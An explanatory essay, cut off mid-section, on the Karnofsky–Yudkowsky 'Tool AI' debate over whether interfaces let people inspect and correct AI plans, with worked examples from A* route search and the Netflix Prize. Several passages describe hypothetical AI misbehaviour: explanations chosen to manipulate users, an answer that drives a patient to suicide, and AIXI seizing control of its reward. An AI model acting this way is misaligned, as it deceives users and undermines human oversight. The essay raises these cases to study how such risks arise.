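# Can interfaces and explanation tools make software understandable enough to develop AI as an inspectable tool?

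## The 2012 dispute over inspecting AI and proving it safe

Tool AI is a proposal to build advanced artificial intelligence as a program that works out what would follow from various actions and shows its conclusions to a person, who checks them and decides what to do. The program takes none of the actions itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for the idea in 2011 and 2012 while assessing the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a small research group that worked on making smarter-than-human AI safe. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later essay on the idea's weaknesses, says he apparently introduced it under that name, though others had probably thought of something similar earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, wrote the main reply to Karnofsky.

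Much of the exchange is about whether a machine that only gives advice would be safe. That debate rests on the more ordinary question of how well people can understand a program by running it and looking at what it does. Karnofsky thought programmers had repeatedly done this with programs whose raw calculations no one could read, but Yudkowsky thought most AI algorithms do not allow it.

In Karnofsky's tool approach, developers run a system, inspect its output and reasons through interfaces, and refine the system before anyone acts on the output. An interface is the part of a program that shows a person its output and lets them question or change it. An explanation tool is software that also states why a system produced an output, or what would have changed it. In the proof-first approach, developers establish by theory or formal proof that a system is safe and useful before they run it.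 A formal proof needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and covers only what the specification includes.

### A program that only reports

The tool approach developed in an argument by email. On 10 May 2011 Karnofsky spoke by telephone with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and founding engineer of Skype who thought the Singularity Institute's work important. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited transcript of the call and the six weeks of emails that followed. On the call Karnofsky said that if someone could design a computer to calculate how the world would respond to different actions, they could design it to report the answer and stop there. Tallinn worried that a powerful enough machine might do harm while working out or testing its answer.

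By 15 May Karnofsky had settled on Google Maps as his example of such a system. The user states a goal, the program returns instructions and shows where they lead, and the user can add constraints and ask again, but the program does not drive the car. On 22 June he extended this to software in general. He wrote that pretty much all software works as "a partner to humans that makes predictions & gives suggestions", with tools for examining those suggestions, and that people wait until they are very confident it is safe before connecting a program to something that acts. He therefore expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level ability or better across all domains, to work this way by default, and he wanted others to explain why it would have to differ.

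Tallinn had pressed Karnofsky on how this would work, and on 18 May Karnofsky wrote out a "Google Maps AGI" in pseudocode, an informal sketch in the style of a programming language. It reads as follows.

1. `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` reads the user's request and turns it into a function that can score any outcome. Karnofsky asked for no more here than a human-quality grasp of what the speaker wants.
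2. `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` starts a loop through every candidate action, on a list that he took as fixed.
3. `$action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data)` predicts what each action would lead to, using a fixed body of data larger than any human could process. Karnofsky pictured human-quality prediction running on superior hardware. This was the only function, he thought, that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.
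4. `$utility = utility_function($action_outcome)` scores the predicted outcome with the function from the first line.
5. An `if` statement compares the score with the best one so far and, when the new score is higher, keeps the new action in place of the old.
6. `report($leading_action)` runs once the loop has finished and displays the winner, through something like a route map.

The program finds the action a that maximises U(P(a, D)), where D is the data, P the prediction and U the user's score, and then prints a. If it executed a instead of printing it, it would be an agent. Holden Karnofsky defined the difference between tools and agents this way in a May 2012 essay, in a passage that a LessWrong reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter. A tool then summarises the calculation, including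 the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky said that in most or all modern software, programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out.

An obvious objection is that the pseudocode does maximise something. Karnofsky answered that the maximising happens only within the calculation. No line tells the program to use its display to bring about a high score, so he saw no reason to expect a deceptive display. He did expect mistakes, such as the program misinterpreting a question and ranking the wrong option first.

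Tallinn wrote in June that the danger was in `prediction_function`. He argued that because he and Karnofsky had defined the system as a full AGI, the prediction step was "a rug" under which every potential problem could disappear. Karnofsky replied that people estimate the consequences of an action without performing it, and that a computer could do the same by applying a formula to digital descriptions of the action and the data. This reply is fair on side effects, but it doesn't explain how a person would check the predictions of a function that, by assumption, predicts better than any person can.

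### What the pseudocode leaves out

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, counted four "magical" components in the sketch: understanding what the user wants, the model of the world, the method for choosing a plan, and the function that explains the plan to the user. He explained that by "magical" he meant only that nobody had yet said how they work.

He spent most time on how the program chooses a plan, because it cannot loop over all possible actions. Google Maps does not check all possible routes either. A programmer building a route planner would start with something like A* search, which extends the most promising partial routes first, judging each by its travel time so far plus an estimate of the time remaining. If that is too slow, the programmer can use weighted A*, which multiplies the estimate by some factor w greater than 1. It finishes sooner, but the route it returns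 may take up to w times as long as the best one. The route therefore depends on the details of the algorithm as well as on the user's goal.

Rubik's Cube is an example of the same problem with no uncertainty involved. Anyone can compute exactly what a sequence of moves does to the cube, but by Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. For general problems he expected a good answer at best, shaped partly by the user's goal and partly by which kinds of answer the search can easily reach. A developer could therefore read the scoring function, approve of every term in it, and still be surprised by the plan.

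The *Reply* also disputed the claim about software in general. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking for the user's approval. Yudkowsky argued that people notice the small part of software that they interact with and forget the rest, which runs without human advice because getting it takes too much time or effort, or adds too little. This seems right about most of what code does, but it does not address Karnofsky's weaker claim that developers could usually make a program show its results before anyone lets it act on them.

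### The four-step loop

Karnofsky answered with a development procedure in a comment on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He based it on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, for the sake of precision. AIXI predicts its future inputs with a weighted sum over a huge set of programs and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it, and Yudkowsky had said that its equations describe a machine that would kill its users and seize control of its own reward. Karnofsky asked how someone who found an efficient approximation of AIXI might make it useful and safe, though he was not recommending AIXI.

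In his step A, programmers write a program that computes an optimal policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) and prints it in a form people can read. The program also has tools for answering questions about the policy, such as how it will affect a particular thing. Fixed algorithms that use no utility function do the printing and answering, and the program has no procedure for carrying out the policy. In step B the programmers run the program and examine the output with those tools. If the policy looks potentially destructive, they adjust the program, for instance by changing the utility it maximises, until the policy looks safe and desirable. In step C people carry out the policy by some means other than the AI. In step D they repeat B and C until they are confident that the system reliably produces safe and desirable policies, "at which point more automation may be called for".

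His May essay gives a small example of how that last step might go. A tool that needed more data would at first only propose how to collect it, and a person would review each proposal. Once experience showed that particular steps worked as intended, the developers could let the system skip review of those steps, so its autonomy would grow one domain at a time. Karnofsky thought this was better than working out a theory of safe AI before anyone had a working AGI, because developers could learn from experiments.

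Yudkowsky's main objection was to step A. The programs inside AIXI have no agreed vocabulary for describing the world. One might represent it as atoms, another as quantum fields or as something no person would recognise, and they share only the output, a prediction of the next sensory 1 or 0. A programmer therefore cannot identify what in them represents a patient or a bridge. As a result, the programmer can make AIXI maximise any function of its inputs but cannot give it a goal about the world outside, and no fixed printing routine could make its policies readable. A powerful planner whose thoughts people can interpret was "not unthinkable", he wrote, but it would at the least be hard to build. The tool for answering questions has a different problem, since every action has an enormous number of effects and the program must identify which of them people care about.

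Karnofsky granted that these problems sound very difficult in the abstract, but he thought ordinary software had repeatedly overcome them. Google Maps works from limited inputs, and he could not make sense of a dump of its calculations, but its display lets him understand what it predicts and roughly why. Developers had consistently preferred to build algorithms that people can understand through interfaces and then improve. He thought this approach was faster than proving things in advance, and safer because it was less likely to put software into use before anyone had established that it worked. He asked why AGI should reverse this pattern.

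The exchange about AIXI shows only that the loop would fail at the first step for at least one precisely defined system. Yudkowsky said that he was not treating AIXI's difficulties as universal, and that his lesson was to look much harder at an equation before believing it does what one wants.

### What Yudkowsky claimed for proof

Karnofsky described the alternative to his loop as proving safety and usefulness "with pure theory" before running anything. Yudkowsky had proposed something narrower, a proof that an AI stays stable as it rewrites its own code. He wrote that an AI with such a proof might work, but he regarded disaster as guaranteed with no proofs at all. He complained of a caricature in which researchers carefully prove something no more relevant than that the processor does its arithmetic correctly. The proof bears part of the burden of safety, he wrote, but "it's carried mostly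 by proving the right thing". He held that most goals that look plausible at first would be deadly even if someone proved that the AI would keep to them.

By Yudkowsky's own account, the hard part is the specification. Karnofsky had put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the design. Yudkowsky replied that 90 per cent was too low if the plan was to rely on mathematics alone. If the plan included a serious effort to choose the right theorem, he asked what Karnofsky could foresee that all those people would miss. He argued that human wishes are complicated, but not infinitely so. That is true but not very reassuring. One commenter pointed out that Google's Chrome browser also has a finite number of bugs, and attackers had recently broken into it by chaining 14 of them together.

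Yudkowsky also planned to keep some parts of an AI understandable to its programmers throughout development. He expected this to be "possibly 30% of total headache", and possibly where his plans would fail, because comprehensibility does not happen naturally. He hoped to limit the AI's early content to concepts that people can follow and to prefer algorithms whose reasons for an output make sense to a human. He also planned to consider which parts could safely be more obscure, to monitor significant events, and to slow the system enough to make monitoring possible. He knew of no other AGI project with such plans, and he said that people in mainstream AI treated comprehensibility as a nice feature and rarely as a necessary one.

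The question of which parts of an AI could be obscure came up again in October 2013, when the two men met with Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who had also been on the 2011 call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* gives the transcript. Amodei asked whether it would be unsafe for a larger AI to include a visual system that had learned from data and whose internal workings nobody could follow. Yudkowsky was basically content with this, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and the component only supplied beliefs about the world. He was more nervous about a component that set policy, especially policy on how the system changed itself. Steinhardt was less convinced that safety has to be built in from the start. He thought it was a matter of degree,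 and that the more technical work was done on safety, the later developers could add it.

Probably the best argument against step D of the loop comes from the same conversation. Yudkowsky would accept that after 1,000 draws from a barrel without a failure, the next has less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, provided the draws are independent and from the same distribution. But 10,000 trials in simulation followed by one in the real world don't meet that condition. Similarly, the confidence developers gain by inspecting a system's suggestions applies to the conditions in which they inspected them, and automating more of the work changes those conditions. Rather than concluding that proof should replace testing, Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts statistically, prove certain properties of the system and add redundant hardware. Yudkowsky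 accepted the comparison only as an aid to intuition, because a superintelligence would be harder.

By this point the two approaches overlap a good deal. Karnofsky's loop doesn't rule out proofs, and Yudkowsky's plans depend on programmers being able to see what their system is doing. The two men disagree about how much inspection alone can achieve and whether it can do so in time.

### The question they left open

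Yudkowsky distrusted the form of Karnofsky's argument as well as its conclusion. He called this kind of argument "reference class tennis". A reference class is a set of past cases that someone groups with a new one to predict how it will turn out. Karnofsky put AGI in a class with map software. The economist Robin Hanson put it with the farming and industrial revolutions, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with technologies that improve at a steady exponential rate. Each got a different forecast, and none could persuade the others to change class. Yudkowsky later gave three signs of such an argument: there are many possible classes, and each person has a favourite; the new thing differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another; and people cite their class in a tone meant to end the discussion. He preferred conversations like his with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in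 which each proposed a particular design and they tried to work out what it would do.

Karnofsky replied briefly that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how best to do what Yudkowsky called reference class tennis, and about how useful it can be. He found it plausible that AGI would need a substantially different approach from normal software, but he did not see what the differences would be or why they pointed towards proof in advance. Another commenter criticized Yudkowsky more sharply, arguing that a player can also win at this game by declaring that the matter belongs to the class of things one should reason about from low-level detail, ignoring how similar things have gone before.

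Both complaints have some merit. The record of map software cannot show that people will understand a machine that out-thinks them. But Yudkowsky also made claims about existing software, which can be tested without an analogy. He wrote that most AI algorithms "are not humanly understandable", and invited doubters to train a neural network and try to find out why it classified something as positive or negative. He also cited the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Karnofsky's intuition was that its builders had good interfaces for seeing why it recommended what it did. He concluded that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how often interfaces can make existing software comprehensible. He said he might look into the question, casually and not as a high priority, and asked the institute for detailed examples of existing algorithms where the tool approach had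 failed and something closer to proof had been necessary. A commenter suggested cryptography and the space shuttle's navigation software.

Neither man said what would count as comprehensible, and the question can't be answered without a definition. A workable standard is that people understand a system well enough to predict the behaviour that matters, find its cause and correct it, each of which can be tested.

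An interface fails the prediction test if people who have used it are no better than before at predicting what the system will do with a new case, even if they like the display. The causal test is harder to run because an explanation may persuade people without being faithful to what actually produced the output. A good check is to change the supposed cause and see whether the output changes with it. The correction test requires that someone can alter the system to remove a fault permanently, without it turning up somewhere else.

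A system can pass one of these and fail another. Yudkowsky said that a person can understand an operating system's memory allocations but can monitor only a tiny fraction of them because they happen so fast, and that picking out the significant ones would take another algorithm. With Google Maps, Karnofsky could anticipate where a route would take him, and he knew in outline that the program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic. But a dump of its calculations would have given him no real sense of what it was doing, so he would have struggled to trace a bad route to the step that caused it. The result also depends on who is inspecting the system, since a user has only the display while an engineer has the code.

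Karnofsky's loop requires all three. Examining a policy in step B means predicting what it would do, and adjusting the program means finding causes and correcting them. Step D is the most demanding, because developers who drop a human review are predicting how the system will behave in cases nobody will inspect.

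## How a display lets a user check a plan

A driver who asks a map program for directions gets a travel time and a line drawn along named roads. The driver can follow the line to check whether it starts and ends in the right places, whether the roads join up, and whether it avoids the motorway if they asked for that. They don't need to know how the program found the route or how many others it compared. Checking a route is much easier than finding one, and the map shows what the driver needs to check it.

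It helps that the program already stores the roads in terms the driver uses. A programmer represents them as a graph, a set of points (junctions) joined by links (roads), each with a number attached, such as minutes of driving. A route is a list of links, so drawing it takes no interpretation. Karnofsky wanted a similar display for a much more general program. In his emails with Tallinn, he described a `report` function that would break an action into its parts and display predictions for different times and under different assumptions. The parts of a drive are stretches of road, but it is less obvious what the parts of a plan to cure a disease would be.

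### How the search finds a route

Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, set out the A* search that Yudkowsky suggested for a route planner, and proved when it finds the cheapest path. The program keeps a list of places that it has reached but not yet continued from, and gives each place n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the length of the shortest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) estimates the distance left to the destination. The program takes the place with the lowest score off the list, follows every road out of it, scores the places those roads lead to, and repeats. It stops when it takes the destination off the list. For road distances, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael suggested using the straight-line distance as h, since no road between two cities can be shorter.

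If h never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* returns a lowest-cost path. Until the search ends, the list always contains some place on a best route that the program has reached at the lowest possible cost. For that place, g is exact and h is not too high, so its score can't exceed the cost of the best route. If the program has also reached the destination by a worse route, the destination has a higher score, so the program will continue from the other place first.

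Suppose a driver wants to go from S to G, through either A or B. The roads take 3 minutes from S to A, 5 from A to G, 2 from S to B and 5 from B to G. The program estimates that G is 2 minutes from A, which is too low, and 5 minutes from B, which is right. Plain A* then searches as follows.

1. From S the program reaches A, which scores 3 + 2 = 5, and B, which scores 2 + 5 = 7.
2. It continues from A and reaches G after 8 minutes. There is no remaining distance to estimate, so G scores 8.
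3. B now has the lowest score, so the program continues from B and reaches G after 7 minutes.
4. G has the lowest score, 7, and the program returns the route through B.

In weighted A*, the score becomes g(n) + W × h(n). A weight W above 1 makes the program more strongly favor places that seem close to the destination, so it spends less time going back to compare alternatives. According to *Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011), weighted A* can often find a nearly optimal solution in a small fraction of the time needed to find an optimal one.

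With W = 2, A scores 3 + 4 = 7 and B scores 2 + 10 = 12. The program continues from A and reaches G with a score of 8. Since 8 is lower than 12, it stops and returns the 8-minute route through A without examining the road from B to G.

### What the map leaves out

The map of the 8-minute route looks fine. The roads exist, they connect, and their times add up to 8 minutes. But the driver can't tell from the map that a 7-minute route exists. To confirm that a route is valid, the driver only needs to check the roads on it, but to confirm that it is the fastest, they must rule out every other route. They could find the faster route by asking for one through B, but they would need some reason to try B.

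Developers can say more about the error because they know the algorithm. If h never overestimates, weighted A\* guarantees that the route here takes at most 14 minutes, twice the best time. The actual loss is usually much smaller. Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019), in *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)*, ran the algorithm on 568 problems from planning competitions, with weights from 1.2 to 16 and six ways of computing the estimate. For five of the six, at least half of the solutions were optimal at every weight, and three-quarters were less than 15 per cent worse than the best. On an industrial vehicle-routing problem, the typical solution was worse than the best once W reached 2, but the worst cases were milder.

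This is good evidence for Karnofsky's view that developers can learn a lot by running a program and measuring its output. But to measure the loss, Holte and colleagues needed to know the best answer, so they chose competition problems with known optimal solutions. They also excluded any problem that at least one combination of weight and estimate failed to solve within their time and memory limits. Nobody can measure the loss on a problem whose best answer is unknown, and people would most want a planner better than themselves for those problems.

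The program can also work out a tighter guarantee for the route it has found. Holte and colleagues describe one that divides the route's travel time by the lowest unweighted score on the list when the search ends. In the example, B is still on the list with an unweighted score of 2 + 5 = 7. This means no route can take less than 7 minutes, so the 8-minute route takes at most 8/7 as long as the best one, or about 14 per cent longer. The program could print that figure beside the map, which would improve on the map alone. The driver would still have to trust that the estimates never run too high, which the route doesn't show and someone who understands the process has to check.

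### Answers that nobody can check by reading

Yudkowsky's objection to `report` was that many useful answers don't come with anything like a route map. In the *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* he imagined asking Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, why a player must move a pawn or lose. The full answer is a search tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position that the program has scored by a rule of thumb. The player can see that the pawn move is legal, but checking that every other move loses would mean examining all of those moves and all of the opponent's replies.

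A display could show the sequence of moves that the program expects. Sometimes that would be enough to check the plan, since a strong player can work through a forced checkmate in three moves, but in most positions it would be one of billions of possible sequences.

Deep Blue's programmers did understand the program in another way. Yudkowsky wrote that people can get Deep Blue to win games without knowing its exact moves because they understand the abstract work it does. A driver with a map is in the opposite position, able to check a route while knowing nothing about how it was found. Understanding the process doesn't let a programmer confirm a particular move, but it helps them improve the program, and they can then see whether it wins more games.

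The *Reply* gives a harder case, in which a planning program proposes a DNA sequence and claims that the resulting protein will cure cancer. A person can read every letter of the sequence and still have no idea whether the protein will fold into the predicted shape. Programs that predict protein structures have improved greatly since 2012, and one of them could be used to check the prediction, but the user would then be trusting another program whose calculations they can't follow. A laboratory could check the shape properly by making the protein and measuring it, but this would be slow and expensive. Further experiments would be needed to find out whether the protein cures cancer and what else it does in the body.

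I think Yudkowsky is right that a display alone isn't enough here. His examples show that the check sometimes has to happen outside the program and can take far more work than reading a map, but they don't show that the answers are uncheckable.

### Effects that the user did not ask about

Karnofsky's program would need information about which effects people care about to answer the question "What will be its effect on X?" Yudkowsky gave the example of two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. If the program describes both plans as "grandmother rescued, house lost", she has no basis for choosing between them.

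He then imagined a plan that frees up a large amount of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection. A program that doesn't know that people value music might not list this as an effect at all. It could be made to report all changes to files, but then it would presumably have to report changes to its own internal files too. A user who had to hear every consequence of a plan would "be there forever".

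Yudkowsky required that the program's descriptions not treat two outcomes as the same if people would value them very differently. To meet this requirement, the programmer must know a good deal about what people value before writing the display. Asking more questions helps only partly. A user who thinks to ask about music will find the problem, but the dangerous effects are the ones nobody thinks to ask about.

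This difficulty mostly doesn't arise with route maps because driving is familiar. The driver already knows that the trip will use fuel and take time, so the map can leave these out. But if a program sends thousands of drivers down the same residential street, each driver sees only a valid route, and no display shows the harm to the people who live there.

### Explanations chosen for their effect

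Yudkowsky suggested that after taking a dozen answers on faith, users would ask for a program that prefers understandable plans. But a program can't maximise understanding until someone defines a way to score it, and the easy things to score are whether users say they understand and whether they approve the plan. A simple, false explanation can score higher on both than a true, complicated one.

Scoring the program on the accuracy of the user's beliefs doesn't remove the problem. Yudkowsky adapted an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient believes it and commits suicide, so the prediction comes true, and the disease is gone at no cost. If the program is scored on the final outcome instead, it may give a false answer that leads the user to do whatever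 scores well. Tallinn similarly listed manipulative answers among the side effects that Karnofsky's program would have to be free of.

Karnofsky's fixed algorithms for printing and answering questions are a partial defence, because they would not choose sentences for their effect on the reader. A fixed rule works well for a route, since it can turn a list of roads into a line on a map. Yudkowsky doubted that one would work for a plan that no person could have devised. He suspected that people, even in ordinary speech, choose words by predicting how the listener will understand them, and that a program explaining a very unfamiliar plan might have to do the same.

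The problem can also return without any such program. If Karnofsky's developers judge each revised policy mainly by the display, they may keep a version that describes its plans more reassuringly without improving them. They can guard against this by comparing the display with other evidence, such as what happened when people carried out earlier plans.

### Where the record of ordinary software applies

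Karnofsky replied that developers of ordinary software had repeatedly overcome such difficulties. That seems true of Google Maps, and it should hold for other outputs that are easy to check, have few side effects, and whose errors appear early.

Checking a plan should take little effort, because people often skip checks that take a lot. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, studied how often people accept an AI's answer when it is wrong. Earlier experiments had found that explanations didn't make people less likely to do this. Vasconcelos and colleagues thought this was because checking the explanation had taken about as much effort as doing the task, as when someone must read an AI's explanation of a passage instead of just reading the passage.

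Five studies tested this with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer. On harder mazes, where the explanation saved more work, they accepted fewer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier or when they were paid more for being correct. A maze is a favourable case, like a road map, because it has a definite solution that anyone can trace. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations help only when they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation.

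The other two conditions limit the harm from problems that a check of the display would miss. If an output has few side effects, an incomplete description does little harm. If errors show up early, users find them while they are easy to fix, and developers learn what to change. For example, a driver who reaches a closed road loses a few minutes and can ask for another route.

An output can fail one condition and still suit Karnofsky's approach. Nobody can check most chess moves by reading the search tree, but a bad move affects only the game, and the result arrives within hours. Developers can therefore improve a chess program by having it play many games. With the plan for freeing storage, anyone can confirm that the space is free, but that check doesn't show what the program deleted. Backups would make a mistaken deletion recoverable if someone noticed it before they expired. The proposed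 cancer drug fails all three conditions, since testing it is expensive, it may affect the whole body, and some of the harm may take years to appear.

Yudkowsky replied to the comparison with maps that nobody gets to AI by extending a route planner to more and more tasks. He wrote that programmers who try this are "doomed", because AI requires a different sort of program, one that works out for itself how to solve the problem. Whether or not he was right about how people would build AI, such a program would lack one of the route planner's main advantages, which is that the programmer decides in advance that the points are junctions and the links are roads. The display depends on that decision.

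## What the Netflix Prize teams could explain

Many of the most useful numbers in the programs that competed for the Netflix Prize were learned from the data and had no assigned meaning, whereas a route planner works with data that represents junctions and roads. The contest is therefore a harder test than a route planner of whether developers can see why their software produces an output. Karnofsky guessed that the teams could and Yudkowsky doubted it, but neither examined how the teams had worked.

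### A contest decided by one number

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post. Its recommender, a system that selects and ranks items for each user, was called Cinematch. It predicted how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. On 2 October 2006 the company offered a million dollars to anyone who could make these predictions 10 per cent more accurate. According to *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009), Netflix released 100 million ratings that 480,000 anonymous customers had given to 17,000 films, and withheld about 3 million of the most recent. Teams could submit predictions for the withheld ratings at most once a day, and received a score.

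The score was the root-mean-square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √( (1/N) Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)² )

where N is the number of ratings. If three predictions miss by 0.5, 0.5 and 2 stars, the average miss is 1 star but the RMSE is about 1.22, because squaring makes the large miss count for more.

Netflix used half of the withheld ratings to score entries on a public leaderboard. It used the other half to decide the prize and kept those scores secret. Cinematch had an error of 0.9525 on the secret half, so the target was 0.8572. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, won in 2009 with an error of 0.8567, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012). A rival team, The Ensemble, had the same score to four decimal places but lost because it submitted later, by 15 to 20 minutes according to *Netflix finishes (and starts)*, an account of the prize ceremony.

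The contest rules did not require teams to give reasons for their predictions. In *Interview with Simon Funk* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2007), Funk, an early contestant, said a friend had recommended the contest because he would need to build only "the guts of the thing--no UI". The friend meant that contestants didn't have to make a product for customers. Teams could still have built displays for their own use, which is what Karnofsky had in mind.

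### Factors that nobody named in advance

The simplest models in the contest were readable enough that anyone could see where a prediction came from. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) gives the example of predicting Joe's rating of *Titanic*. The average rating of all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above average, and Joe is a critical viewer who rates films 0.3 stars below average, so the prediction is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. But this baseline doesn't account for whether Joe likes that kind of film.

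Latent-factor models adjust the baseline for how well a film suits a particular viewer. A latent factor is a number that the program learns for each film and each viewer in order to predict ratings, with no meaning assigned in advance. The program multiplies each of the film's factors by the viewer's matching factor and adds up the results. For a film with factors (1, 0.5) and a viewer with factors (0.8, 0.2), this gives 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, which the program adds to the baseline. To find the factors, the program predicts ratings already in the dataset, changes the factors slightly to reduce each error, and repeats this over the whole dataset many times. A penalty on large values, called regularisation, makes the program less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

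People can try to name the factors afterwards. Bell and colleagues drew a map of films with one axis running from serious to escapist and another from films for women to films for men. They warned that factors may stand for something hard to describe, like quirkiness, or that people may not be able to interpret them at all.

One mathematical reason to be wary of the names is that the ratings can't show which set of axes is right. If someone turns the axes of the example by 45 degrees, the film's factors become about (1.06, −0.35) and the viewer's (0.71, −0.42). Every number has changed, but the products still add up to 0.9. In a basic model of this kind, turning the axes leaves this sum the same for every film and viewer, and the usual penalty doesn't change either. So a person may find a direction on the map along which films become more serious even if the program has no factor for seriousness.

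In one of Koren's models, increasing the number of factors from 20 to 200 reduced the error on the leaderboard from 0.8914 to 0.8814. His most accurate factor model used 2,000 factors and had an error of 0.8762. Someone could try to label 20 factors by looking at the films at either end of each one, but labelling 2,000 would take far more work.

### Where the 107 algorithms came from

On 1 October 2007 Bell, Koren and Chris Volinsky, the BellKor team, submitted a weighted sum of 107 sets of predictions. It improved on Cinematch by 8.43 per cent and won a $50,000 progress prize. Yudkowsky mistakenly applied the number to the later winner of the million-dollar prize, which he described as a blend of 107 algorithms. Even the 2007 entry had fewer than 107 different algorithms, because Bell and colleagues say that many of the 107 were variations on the same few methods with different settings.

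The 2009 winner was much bigger. It was an ensemble, a predictor that combines the outputs of many separate models. In the last step, the team gave each set of predictions a weight and added them up. *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) reports that this step had 820 degrees of freedom before the team shrank the weights to limit overfitting, which means it combined about 820 sets of predictions. Some of those sets were themselves blends of others. So Yudkowsky had the wrong entry, but the 2009 winner would have strengthened his argument.

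However, most of the predictors in the ensemble improved accuracy very little. *bellkor algorithm overview* (2008) quotes the BellKor team's 2007 remark that "far fewer results are really necessary", along with the figures for two small blends. A blend of 3 sets of predictions had an error of 0.8793, and a blend of 11 was 8 per cent better than Cinematch. In 2009 Koren used a method based on decision trees to combine 454 predictors and got an error of 0.8603, only 0.0003 lower than the 0.8606 he got with 75 of them.

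Töscher and colleagues similarly found that 18 sets of predictions were enough to pass the 10 per cent mark. Eleven of the 18 were nonlinear blends containing many models, so the result is harder to understand than a combination of 18 single models would be. Koren's factor model with 2,000 factors is a fairer comparison. On the public half of the ratings, the winning ensemble reduced the error from Cinematch's 0.9514 to 0.8554, and Koren's single model achieved about 78 per cent of that reduction.

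### How the teams found their improvements

Some of the progress came from observing how customers behave. The BellKor team realised that people don't choose films to rate at random, so the list of films someone has rated is informative even without the star ratings. They also found that ratings drift over time. Koren's baseline adjusts for each film separately in periods of roughly ten weeks. It also adjusts for each viewer daily, because the ratings someone enters on one day tend to cluster around a single value.

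Nobody established why the ratings cluster. Koren suggested the viewer's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or a different member of the household using the account. Töscher and colleagues thought it hard to say whether shared accounts or changing moods were responsible. Discounting the effect was still enough to improve the model.

The clearest case of a team finding an improvement first and a reason later involved frequency, their term for the number of films a viewer rated on the same day. Martin Piotte and Martin Chabbert, two members of the winning team, noticed that it helped to predict ratings. Koren added it to his baseline, which did not match viewers' tastes to films, and the error fell from 0.9555 to 0.9278, lower than Cinematch's.

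He then tried to work out why. Frequency helped when he attached it to films, but much less when he attached it to viewers, and most of the benefit disappeared once the model also had information about tastes. He theorized that people who rate many films in one sitting rely on memory. They remember a popular film if they loved it and forget it if they didn't, so the ratings it gets in these sessions are unusually high. A notoriously bad film gets unusually low ratings because the people who remember it are the ones who hated it. In *The Pragmatic Theory solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, Piotte and Chabbert (2009) similarly suggested that ratings given months after a viewing differ from those given straight away. They mention one customer who rated 5,446 films in a day.

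This is real understanding, and it affects how a recommender should be built. If Koren was right, frequency reflects which films people choose to rate rather than what they like, so a recommender should filter it out. But he called this a hypothesis that needed further validation, and said Netflix might have better data for this, such as how long ago a customer had watched the film.

Much of the work was trial and error, judged by the score. Koren set nearly all of his models' constants by trying different values and keeping those that gave the lowest error on ratings the team could see. Piotte and Chabbert described their strategy as trying "anything and everything". They admitted that some of their predictors might have no proper theoretical or psychological grounding, and that they had kept them because they helped the blend. Töscher and colleagues tried effects such as the average length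 of the titles a customer had rated and the percentage of those titles with a number in them. Siegel (2009), in *Casual Rocket Scientists*, introduced an interview with Chabbert as a case for adept engineering over innovative science.

The team even calculated the weights of the final blend from scores. To find the best weights, they needed to know how closely each set of predictions x followed the hidden ratings y, which depends on the sum of x times y. They could not see y, but ordinary algebra gives

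Σxy = ½ [ Σy² + Σx² − Σ(y − x)² ]

The team could calculate the first sum on the right from the variance of the hidden ratings, which was public, and the second from its own predictions. The third is N times the square of the error Netflix had sent back. The team could therefore choose the weights without seeing any of the ratings it was trying to predict.

One contestant had expected this approach to fail. In a forum post that Yudkowsky (2006) quotes in *The Netflix challenge and the advance of Science*, he compared the leading methods to Ptolemy's astronomy, which described the planets' motions accurately but rested on a false theory. The leaders were stuck at an error of about 0.90, and he thought further progress would need someone to do for psychology what Newton did for astronomy. The teams later reduced the error to 0.8567 without such a breakthrough in psychology.

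### Splitting a score among past films

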